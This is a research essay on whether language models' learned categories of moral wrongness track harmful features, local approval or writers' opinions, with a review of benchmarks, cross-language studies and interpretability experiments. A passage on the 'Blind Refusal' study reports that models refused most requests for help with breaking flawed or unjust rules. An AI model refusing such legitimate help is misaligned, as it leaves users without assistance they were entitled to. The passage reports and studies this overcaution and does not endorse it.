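Text about right and wrong contains information about cases, conditions and the practice of judging. Suppose a story in the training text describes the householder who beat his servant for dropping a cup, and a character calls the beating wicked. That is information about a case. A preacher who writes that no master should strike a servant over a trifle gives information about the conditions people apply. Diaries and court reports contain information about the practice, such as whether neighbours shun a man who beats his servants and whether magistrates fine him.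 On some views, this practice anchors the conditions.

A model could learn a lot about all of these. Grindrod (2024), in *Modelling Language*, argues that language models can serve as scientific models of a language, understood as something external and social. Perhaps they could model a moral practice in the same way. But text is an uneven record of such a practice, since householders, for example, presumably left more diaries than their servants did.

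But what a model has learned about a practice need not affect how it sorts cases. The soldier with an accurate handbook of war crimes might also read the history of the Geneva Conventions. He would then know something about the anchors, but he would still classify killings by looking them up in the handbook.

A short search of the web and preprints found no work that applies Epstein's distinction between grounding and anchoring to language models, though the search was too short to rule out such work. The closest work found is *LLMs grasp morality in concept* by Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), who treat values such as fairness as "social objects" with long and conflicting histories. They suggest that the body of all text is a good model of a society's shared system of meanings. They argue that a language model trained on enough of it has therefore already grasped morality "in concept" before developers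 try to give it any particular values. They add that cultures with strong oral traditions may be lost from such a model.

*The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (2026) starts from Searle's account of institutional facts. It argues that a model can reproduce the style of institutional speech without tracking what makes it institutional, namely that the speaker holds a position, has obligations, and answers to a public. This matters for anchoring because a judge and a newspaper columnist can write the same sentence about what counts as cruelty, but only the judge's sentence helps to set up a legal category. However, text often shows who is speaking. A court report, for example, names the judge and the case. A model could learn the difference from such signs, but it would take experiments to find out whether any model does.

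### Three things a model could track

There are at least three hypotheses about what a learned category of wrongness tracks:

- *Features:* the features that ground wrongness, such as the servant's pain and the triviality of her fault.
- *Local approval:* whether the people described in the case approve or disapprove.
- *Writers' say:* what the writers of the training text would say about the case.

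In ordinary text these mostly go together. Writers tend to condemn cruelty and to describe neighbours who condemn it too. To tell the hypotheses apart, we have to vary the harm and the approval independently. In each case below, the servant has dropped a cup. The last hypothesis has two columns because its verdicts depend on who the writers were.

| Case | Features | Local approval | Writers' say, if they condemn such beatings | Writers' say, if they think masters may beat servants |
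|---|---|---|---|---|
| He beats her, and the town disapproves | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Not wrong |
| He beats her, and the town approves | Wrong | Not wrong | Wrong | Not wrong |
| He lets it pass, and the town disapproves of his leniency | Not wrong | Wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| He lets it pass, and the town approves | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |

The two middle rows separate *features* from *local approval*. A test of ordinary stories would contain few such cases, so a model could score very well on it by tracking only the characters' reactions.

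*Features* and *writers' say* are harder to tell apart. If the writers condemn such beatings, the verdict is the same under both hypotheses in every row. The verdicts differ only where the writers are mistaken about what is wrong, as in the two rows where the writers instead excuse the beating. A test therefore needs a case that the writers got wrong, and a way to know they got it wrong that does not rely only on what they wrote.

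Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Making AI Intelligible*, raise a similar problem about a program that learns the label "high risk" from examples labelled by someone called Pat. It could have learned to pick out what is high risk, or what Pat *thinks* is high risk. Wherever Pat is right, the two come to the same thing. (They use the word "anchoring" for the way a word gets attached to a property, which is closer to metasemantics than to Epstein's relation.)

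The choice between these hypotheses affects what counts as an error. Pock and colleagues imagine a model that classifies "helping a friend spread fake news" as morally unproblematic. They suggest that this classification, which developers would normally treat as a mistake and correct, might reveal a system of moral meaning that really exists in society. If the model reflects what the writers of its training text would say, its classification could accurately describe their views and still be a bad guide to conduct. The model could also be responding to the words "helping a friend", in which case the classification would reveal nothing about anyone's morality.

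The town's opinion could also affect a model's verdict even if the model is tracking something else. If a story says only that the householder punished the servant and that the neighbours were appalled, a sensible reader takes their reaction as evidence that the punishment was severe. A fair test has to describe the beating in enough detail that the reaction adds no information about its severity. Even then, approval can make the harm worse, because a servant in a town that approves of beatings has nobody to turn to. Approval might therefore make a model *more* likely to call the beating wrong if the *features* hypothesis is true, but should make it less likely to do so if the *local approval* hypothesis is true.

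The same model could track different things for different actions. Whether passing the port to the right is bad manners depends on the custom at that table. It would be a mistake for a model to ignore local practice in that case, or to rely on it when judging the beating.

The table leaves out some possibilities. To predict text by many kinds of people, a model has to predict what both a reformer and a defender of corporal punishment would write. It may therefore have several categories of wrongness, and which one it uses may depend on how a question is worded. Later training on people's ratings could favour one of these, in which case the model may be tracking the raters' opinions as well as the writers'. Cappelen and Dever's *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* discusses the possibility that a model's category matches none of ours. Such a category could agree with *features*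 in all four rows and differ from it in cases that nobody has thought to test.

### What verdicts cannot show

Even if a model passed every test of this kind, and its learned category exactly matched the grounding conditions for wrongness, we could not tell from this whether human practice anchors those conditions. This is an inference from Epstein's framework that neither he nor the philosophers who write about language models have drawn.

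Take two theories that agree on the grounding conditions:

- *Realist theory:* an act is wrong if it meets conditions C, and no practice set those conditions up.
- *Anchor theory:* an act is wrong if it meets conditions C, and our practices set those conditions up.

Both theories imply the same verdict on any act we describe, because the verdict depends only on whether the act meets C. A model's errors are therefore the same under both theories, namely the cases where it departs from C.

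The point can be put in terms of probability. Let R be the realist theory, A the anchor theory and V the model's verdicts. If the theories also agree about what people wrote and how the developers trained the model, V is equally likely on each of them. It follows from Bayes' theorem that

P(R | V) / P(A | V) = P(R) / P(A)

In words, the verdicts leave the relative probability of the two theories exactly where it was.

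Stranger cases do not help distinguish the two theories. If Epstein is right about universality, the beating is wrong on both theories even in a world where everyone approves of it, as in the example of slavery. If the model answered "not wrong", that would suggest it treats local attitudes as *grounds*.

The theories seem to predict different things about learning, but the difference is hard to test. If practice sets the conditions for wrongness, a record of the practice should contain nearly everything a model needs to learn what is wrong. If wrongness is independent of practice, whole societies can be mistaken about it, and a model trained on their writings should learn their mistakes. We would have to recognise those mistakes to count them, and the people who check the model's judgments learned their morality from much the same practice, so they are likely to miss the same mistakes.

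Asking the model directly what makes cruelty wrong is no better as a way to find out what it has learned. It can write an essay that draws on philosophers who disagree about the answer, but the essay may not reflect how the model judges cases, just as a student can defend relativism in an essay and go on judging cases as before.

Anything that anchors the category is outside the model, as the treaties on war crimes are outside the soldier's handbook, so looking inside the model would not reveal it either. Cappelen and Dever observe that looking inside a dollar does not show its value. Researchers who examine a model's internal numbers may still find that some change with the harm in a story and others with the town's reaction, which would be good evidence about the three hypotheses.

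The fact that a model learned a moral category from a human practice does not show that the practice set the category up, because how someone learned a category is a different matter from why the category has the conditions it does. Models also learn multiplication from text, and this gives no reason to think that the writers made 7 × 8 equal 56. Children learn right and wrong from the people around them, and observing how they learn has not settled the philosophical dispute about moral realism.

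### When the practice changes

Suppose developers train one model only on text from a time when most writers thought a master could beat his servants, and another on text from today. The first model classifies the beating over the cup as not wrong, and the second as wrong. A realist will say that the first model is mistaken, as were the writers it learned from. An anchor theorist can say that the practice changed, that different anchors set up a different category, and that the first model applies the earlier category correctly.

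The anchor theorist could also agree with the realist that the old model is mistaken, if the people who wrote its training text had failed to notice what was already wrong by the standards of their own practice. So the old model's verdict fits at least three accounts of what it learned.

Other words also show the difference between a discovery and a change of meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) discuss "water" in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* When scientists found out that water is H₂O, they made a discovery about water without changing what the word meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, mention that "awful" did change its meaning, having once meant inspiring awe. If a model trained on old sermons calls a cathedral awful, it is using the word in that older sense and not criticizing the building.

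Moral reform looks more like the case of water, at least to the reformers. People who campaigned against beating servants told the masters that the beatings were wrong, rather than proposing a new use for the word "wrong." This is some evidence that both sides were applying the same category, though something may still have set that category up.

The same problem arises for Cappelen and Dever's example of a cancer detector whose categories drift, even though hardly anyone doubts that there are facts about cancer to discover. Suppose that after years of further training, such a detector also flags a kind of harmless growth. We could say that it has become worse at detecting cancer, or that it now detects something slightly different and does so well. Its outputs are the same on either description. The first description is the useful one for a hospital, which bought the machine to find cancer.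 Someone who asks a model what is morally wrong is in a similar position. Telling her that the old model correctly applies a category that people no longer use would not help her decide what to do.

Legal categories can change more simply. If a town lowers its speed limit from 30 to 20 miles per hour, a model trained on older text may still classify driving there at 25 as legal, which was correct only before the change. The limit in force is one of the grounds for whether driving at 25 is legal, so changing it does not raise the question of a new category.

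Models may also contribute to changes in practice. Pock and colleagues note that text written by models is increasingly used to train later ones. Beyer (2025), in *Social Construction in the Age of AI*, examines how people's use of chatbots creates new social kinds, such as AI companions. If practice anchors wrongness, and people ask models what is wrong and repeat the answers, the answers could slowly change the anchors. Models could have this effect without taking part in the practice as people do, just as an etiquette book can change table manners. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, distinguish taking part in norms from being used within them, and argue that models inherit their competence from human authors.

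### Patterns of words

All three hypotheses assume that a model tracks something the text is about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think it learns only which tokens tend to occur together. Before the model processes a text, a program breaks the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. The word "wrong" gets the same number in "She took the wrong train" as in "It was wrong to beat her". The same kind of system can also learn from brain scans or protein sequences, and they think nothing in it encodes that its numbers stand for words.

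They are right that the two uses of "wrong" enter the model as the same numbers, but later stages of processing combine each token's representation with those of the tokens around it, so the two representations can soon differ. More importantly, how a model sorts cases depends on whether the word patterns it relies on are crude or subtle. A model that relied on a crude pattern linking "beat" and "servant" with "wrong" would classify "the householder beat his servant at draughts" as wrong. It might also pass over a story in which a girl is caned until she cannot stand, because the story contains neither word.

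In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that a model's internal states and outputs can be about the world even if it learned only from text. They explain in a later post on the paper that training a model to predict may favour internal states that track the structure that generated the data. Stories about beatings are coherent because beatings hurt people. A model that represents who is hurt, and how badly, could predict the next word in many differently phrased stories where a model relying on a list of violent words would often fail.

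What a model learns about moral categories depends on how much it needs to learn to predict text. If crude patterns predict moral text well enough, training is unlikely to produce anything better, so the argument shows only what a model could learn, not what any model has learned. But if a pattern does match harm across every wording and language, calling it a *mere* pattern adds little, since someone who reads about the servant in a book also has only the words to go on.

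### Does a model's "wrong" refer to anything?

Even if a model sorts actions well, its words may not refer to anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only because of the speaker's intentions. If Sita says "There is something in the boot", what she has said depends on whether she means footwear or the back of a car. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think models have no such intentions, and conclude that their output is strictly meaningless, although people can still learn from it.

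Mandelkern and Linzen draw the opposite conclusion from the history of words. They describe a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. If Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about *Peano*, even though his only substantive belief about Peano is false. Ants that accidentally traced the same sentence in the sand would not be talking about anybody. Luke differs from the ants because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. The words in a model's training text have the same kind of history, so the model's words may refer too. They do not claim that this settles the matter, because it is unclear whether a model belongs to the community in the relevant sense.

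Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with Saul Kripke's point that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. To borrow a name's reference, a speaker has to intend to use the name as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated this objection and argue that the required intention must be very slight, since small children refer to things without having any thoughts about reference. They leave open whether a model can have even that. Cappelen and Dever also argue that a model's words can refer, but they think the standard theories of reference are too closely tailored to human beings and need revising first.

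The three hypotheses are about how a model sorts cases, so they do not depend on whether its words refer. A machine that sorts coins by size tracks size, although it refers to nothing. But reference affects how we describe a model's failures. Suppose a model tracks local approval and so classifies the beating in the approving town as not wrong. If its word "wrong" gets its reference from our community, as "Peano" did for Luke, the model has produced a false sentence about wrongness. If its words refer to nothing, the sentence is neither true nor false, and only a person who relied on it could be mistaken. Likewise, the model trained on old text can be wrong about our category, or right about an earlier one, only if its word refers to that category.

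There may also be no definite answer as to which category a model's moral word refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen mention that a model's training text comes from many communities, which might make the reference of its words indeterminate. This hardly matters for "Peano", since nearly everyone who writes the name is talking about the same man. It does matter for "wrong" if the anchor theory is true and the communities' practices differ enough to set up different categories. The histories of use behind the model's word would then lead back to several categories, and its training might not have settled which one the word refers to.

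## What do experiments show about the moral categories that models learn?

A learned category of wrongness might track the *features* that ground wrongness, *local approval* or *writers' say*. These hypotheses predict different verdicts only if an experimenter changes one of these factors and keeps the others fixed. Early experiments instead measured how often a model's verdicts agreed with people's.

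### Agreement with people

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released the best-known early test, a set of questions called ETHICS, in 2020. According to *Mini Minds* (2023), its five tasks cover justice, virtue, duties and their exceptions, which of two scenarios is more pleasant, and commonsense morality. *Mini Minds* found that some very small models generally did better than existing baselines on the single-sentence tasks, and suggests that the simple speech in their training text, including speech addressed to children, helped. Parts of ETHICS therefore seem not to require a large model.

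In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang and colleagues (2021) introduced Delphi, a model trained specifically to answer moral questions. They trained it on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations, which crowdworkers had made for earlier datasets, including part of ETHICS. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports 1.75 million judgments for the later journal version and says that most came from educated crowdworkers in the United States. It also says that Delphi handled small changes of context better than the models in the ETHICS study.

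Like the program that learned from Pat's labels, Delphi could have learned what is wrong or only what its crowdworkers think is wrong. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) makes the related complaint that Delphi's creators presented it as describing people's moral judgments but also suggested using it to reason about equity and inclusion.

General-purpose models now answer moral questions without the kind of training Delphi had, and researchers have become warier of agreement as a measure. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study, led by Matthew Grizzard, that compared predictions by two older models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. Both findings can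 be true because correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. The models tended to rate bad actions as worse than people did, and good and neutral ones as better.

### The same verdict for other reasons

Models and people can give different reasons for the same verdict. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) collected verdicts and reasons from both on 500 items derived from ETHICS. Several models agreed closely with the majority of people on the verdicts. But the models mentioned harm, safety, justice and general wrongness more often than people did, and promises, trust and the particular context less often.

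The human annotators and the models differed most clearly on duties. For example, a lodger who promised to feed a neighbour's cat might say she needn't because she has bought a new hat. The annotators frequently classified such weak excuses as *irrelevant* to the duty, while the models tended to classify the whole situation as *morally wrong*. Both labels imply that the excuse fails, but only the annotators' label identifies why, which is that buying a hat has no bearing on the promise.

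The study undermines the inference from matching verdicts to matching categories. It does not prove that the models track different features from people, because the reasons that people and models state may not be what produced their verdicts.

Haas and colleagues (2026) distinguish *moral performance*, producing acceptable answers, from *moral competence*, producing them for morally appropriate reasons. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), they argue that tests of performance face a "facsimile problem", because a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two further difficulties they raise, which are that moral judgment depends on many interacting considerations and that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives.

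Newer tests are meant to measure moral competence. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) assess whether a model identifies the relevant features of a case, weighs them, connects them with reasons, reaches a coherent judgment and notices when information is missing. They criticize earlier tests for relying on ready-made scenarios with the moral features already highlighted. Another test, MoReBench, has 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 criteria written by experts, according to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*.

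Models may also answer ready-made scenarios from memory. MINT Lab mentions that GPT-4 scored about as well as graduate students on the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire about moral dilemmas. Psychologists have used that questionnaire since the 1970s and published a great deal about it. ETHICS has been public since 2020. A model trained on the web may have read the questions along with the answers, in which case its score provides little evidence for or against any of the three hypotheses. Researchers usually guard against this by writing new cases, although a new case can still closely resemble an old one.

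### Changing what matters, and what doesn't

For *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) wrote pairs of phrases that differ in only one to three tokens, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". Five annotators who didn't know what results the researchers expected rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 80 moral pairs on which at least four agreed.

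They showed the pairs to 14 openly available models and compared the probabilities of next words such as "right" and "wrong". Depending on the model and the prompt, the models preferred the better version, at least slightly, in 57 to 80 of the 80 pairs, as *features* predicts. But "mocking" is already almost a word of blame, so a model with a crude list of good and bad words could pass too. The result is also consistent with *writers' say*, since hardly anyone writes in favour of mocking crying children.

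Other tests change a feature whose importance people dispute. In a story from *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), a criminal gang has kidnapped hostages. A second version replaces "hostages" with "your family" but keeps the available actions and the moral rule at stake the same. If a model's choice changes, we cannot call this a mistake or an improvement without deciding whether family ties should matter.

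A model that tracks *features* should also give the same verdict when only irrelevant details change, but models often haven't. Imbue, an AI company, reported that simple rewordings of ethical scenarios made GPT-3, a model from 2020, fail systematically. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments "cannot be upheld".

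*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports more mixed results. It measured the probability that each of four models assigned to the moral action when the text contained irrelevant distractions. The table gives the lowest and highest averages across the study's four conditions for scenarios with little moral ambiguity.

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
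| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.5% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.1% | 99.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 95.8% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.8% | 99.8% |

The average for GPT-4.1, the only one of the four that isn't a small open model, hardly changed. It also stayed between 70.0% and 71.8% in the more ambiguous scenarios, so the stability probably wasn't just a result of easy cases. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so its verdicts on individual cases may still have changed.

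*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) asked eight models to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. Irrelevant changes significantly altered how many features the models listed, but had less effect on which ones. The paper calls this result optimistic. It fits *features* fairly well, though a model can list the right features and still give a verdict that doesn't depend on them.

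Sensitivity to phrasing is a problem for all three hypotheses. If a model's verdict depends on whether an option is labeled with a number or a letter, the verdict isn't based on harm, approval or anyone's opinion. A single prompt is therefore poor evidence of a learned category, and a model's most frequent answer has to be measured across many wordings.

### If the teacher allowed it

To separate *features* from *local approval*, an experimenter has to change what people permit while keeping the harm the same. The psychologist Elliot Turiel began doing this with children in the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his work in *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, which shares its title with Southwood's paper. Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg had thought that young children see all rules alike, as things adults impose. Turiel thought that children distinguish moral rules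 from conventions early on, and he needed a test that would show it.

The experimenter describes a simple transgression, such as pushing another child off a swing, and then asks questions of these kinds:

1. Was it wrong?
2. Would it be wrong if the principal said there was no rule against it?
3. Would it be wrong at another school, in another country or at another time?
4. Why is it wrong?

In Turiel's classification, a child treats an act as a *moral* transgression if they say it is wrong and would still be wrong whatever the principal said and wherever it happened. The child treats it as a *conventional* transgression if they say it is wrong here but would be fine with permission or at another school. Turiel expected children to explain moral transgressions by harm, injustice or rights, and conventional ones by things like custom, authority or punishment.

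The results strongly supported him. Children typically said that hitting and stealing would be wrong even with permission, but that chewing gum in class or calling the teacher by her first name would be acceptable with permission. Most children made the distinction by age four. Critics such as Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt objected that people in non-Western cultures treat a much wider range of acts as moral issues, so the link between morality and harm may not hold everywhere.

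The question about the principal serves the same purpose as the example of the town that approves of beating servants. A child who says that hitting would still be wrong is responding to more than what the authorities allow. With chewing gum, the rule is one of the grounds of the wrongness, just as the custom is with passing the port.

Several searches found no study that gave a language model Turiel's full interview. The closest use of his categories is in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, where people compared explanations written by humans with explanations written by a computer program. The explanations covered moral transgressions, such as punching a boy in the face, and conventional ones, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. People preferred the program's explanations, especially for the moral transgressions. This result concerns how good the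 explanations seemed, so it doesn't show whether the program would change its verdict on the T-shirt if the family had asked for informal dress.

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, varied rules and authorities. Their 1,290 cases are requests for help with breaking a rule. Except in a control group where the rules are just, the rule or its application is flawed, or the user has a good reason to break it. For example, a housing policy discriminates by family status, or an employer has changed a rule retroactively. The researchers tested 18 model configurations, including versions of Claude 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1. The models refused 75.4% of the requests where the rule did not deserve compliance, although they engaged with the reason it didn't in 57.5% of cases.

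A refusal doesn't necessarily mean that the model thinks breaking the rule is wrong. A person can think a rule unjust and still decline to help someone evade it. The refusals are therefore not clear evidence that models track authority. Pattison and colleagues connect them with safety training, which comes after the initial training on text. That training may have made the models more cautious about rules without changing how they judge them. Another model, GPT-5.4, classified the answers. The 75.4% figure covers only the defective rules, so it doesn't by itself show how much a rule's legitimacy matters to the models.

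Turiel's interview would be easy to adapt for models, but it would need new examples. Textbooks and articles have discussed his for decades, so a model might repeat the standard answers. If a model passed with new examples, that would be evidence against *local approval*. The model could still be tracking *writers' say*, because the people who wrote its training text also make Turiel's distinction.

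### Asking in another language

*Writers' say* predicts that if Danish and Hindi writers condemn different things, a model might give different verdicts on the same case in the two languages.

Some studies that compare models with surveys can't test this, because they ask the models about other people's opinions. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) uses the World Values Survey, in which people in 55 countries said how justifiable they found 19 things, such as divorce and cheating on taxes. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) uses that survey and one by the Pew Research Center. Even a model that matched the surveys perfectly might not use its knowledge of those opinions when someone asks whether cheating on taxes is wrong.

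*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates some of these questions by asking models "Is it right to report?", "Do people report?" and "Do you report?" about the same situation. This distinguishes a judgment about what is right from a prediction of what people do. However, the study interprets the first question as asking what society approves of, so it still doesn't separate *features* from approval.

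*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) tested the prediction about languages more directly. It collected ratings in nine languages of how acceptable the acts in a set of stories were. The institutional rules were explicit in 15 stories and ambiguous in another 15, and nine more stories served as controls. When the rules were ambiguous, ratings in Danish and Japanese were markedly harsher than in Hindi and Bengali on stories about a predatory state and about betrayal within an organisation. Denmark and Japan score better on an index of perceived corruption, so the pattern partly matches differences between the societies where people write these languages.

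This gives some support to *writers' say*, but the ambiguity allows another explanation. When the rules are unclear, the model may assume different rules for an office in Copenhagen than for one in Kolkata, and judge both by the same standard. Making the rules explicit should remove that difference, but in Thai, unlike any other language, the ratings went from relatively permissive to markedly restrictive when the rules were explicit. The study describes its breakdown by story and language as exploratory, so these differences need replication.

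If a model's verdicts in a language come mostly from text written by speakers of that language, the verdicts should also fit those speakers' values. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested this with dilemmas that people had judged separately in each language and a questionnaire about their moral values. It found only sparse and inconsistent associations between those values and the models' decisions. This counts against a simple version of *writers' say* in which a model adopts the views of whoever writes the language it is using. A model might instead carry over opinions from its English text, or from the people who rated its answers.

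Experiments based on the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a driverless car should spare in an accident, show a different kind of mismatch. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that larger models came close to average human preferences but made them nearly absolute, while people's answers were more graded. How closely the models matched people also varied with the language of the prompt. If a model reproduced the full range of people's answers, its own answers should be roughly as divided. Nearly absolute preferences could arise if a model had learned only which answer is most common, or if later training had rewarded confident answers.

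All these comparisons are between languages or countries, not historical periods, so they can't show whether a model trained only on old text would excuse the householder.

### Which parts of a model carry the verdict?

Experimenters can also change a model's internal activity and see whether its verdict changes. Liga and colleagues did this with *attention heads*, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. They gave a model the prompt "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally" and scored how strongly it favoured positive next words over negative ones. They then reran the prompt, replacing one head's output with its output for the "comforting" version, and took the change in the score as that head's effect.

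They wanted to know whether any heads are specifically moral. Using an older set of pairs, they found ten heads in each model that seemed to be. They then tested these heads on new pairs, including 107 that involved prudence, etiquette, taste or the quality of evidence. For example, one can greet the host on arriving at a party, or avoid the host. To compare pairs fairly, they calculated each head's *share* of the total effect:

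share of head h on pair i = |eᵢₕ| / Σₖ |eᵢₖ|

Here eᵢₕ is the effect of head h on pair i, and the sum runs over all the heads in the model. If the ten heads were specific to morality, their share should be larger on moral pairs than on the others. The ratio of the two shares averaged 1.00 over the 14 models, with a 97.5% confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.07. Without the word "morally" in the prompt, the ratio was 0.90. The models seem to use the same heads to judge cruelty and bad manners.

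Those heads also matter outside the new pairs. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, removing them reduced the difference between a model's scores for acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by only 1 to 3%. The memory problem is less serious here because the experiment tests which parts of the model produce a verdict, not whether the verdict is correct.

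The researchers had also used another technique to find patterns of activity, called *features*, that appeared to respond to moral content, but in one model 91 of these were mostly detecting the word "morally". Their average activity was 0.150 on moral prompts ending in "morally" and 0.001 on neutral prompts. Ending the neutral prompts in "morally" raised it to 0.096, and ending the moral prompts in "typically" instead lowered it to 0.007.

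Yet the models do have some information about which standard is at stake. When prompted to complete what a phrase was "a matter of", they gave the highest probability, out of five standards, to the one the annotators had chosen 81 to 92% of the time. In seven of eight models, interfering with the internal direction that carries this information weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2 to 11%. The models can therefore distinguish morality from etiquette, but they make little use of the distinction when judging which act is better. The experiments did not test whether they would use it when somebody changes the rules, which is Turiel's question.

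Liga and colleagues also compared models before and after *instruction tuning*, later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The distribution of effects over the heads changed little, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Their overall size changed more, falling by 48% in one small model and rising by 20% in the largest. This suggests that the mechanisms for evaluating conduct come mainly from the initial training on text. But the researchers gave the tuned models plain text to complete instead of using the usual chat format, so the comparison may underestimate what tuning changes. The models were also far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

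Other studies look for structure within morality. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) combined each of two framings of moral questions, one based on rules and one on consequences, with both permissive and prohibitive answers. In three models from different developers, the two framings corresponded to separate internal directions, and intervening on these directions affected the models' answers. Shi tested this on new phrasings, including pairs where the framings call for opposite answers, which makes it less likely that the models were only recognising familiar sentences. Shi claims only that the models are sensitive to *styles* of moral reasoning.

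*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for directions that correspond to broad moral concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. It tests them by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of a direction v to the model's internal state h:

h′ = h + αv

If v carries information about care that the model uses, a larger α should have a larger effect on its answers about care. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports such an effect in the model OLMo-2 7B. Removing the direction for one concern also damaged the model's text about that concern more than its text about others. But the paper describes these checks as preliminary, because it did not compare their effects with those of changing a random direction. The result on ETHICS is more convincing because it includes a comparison with random heads.

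None of these interventions separates *features* from *local approval* or *writers' say*. Mocking a crying child hurts the child, and both the people nearby and nearly every writer would disapprove, so a head that responds to the difference could be responding to any of these. The copying method could test *local approval* with two stories that describe the same beating in full, where the town approves in only one. If copying a head's output from one story to the other changed the model's verdict, that head would be carrying information about approval that the model uses.
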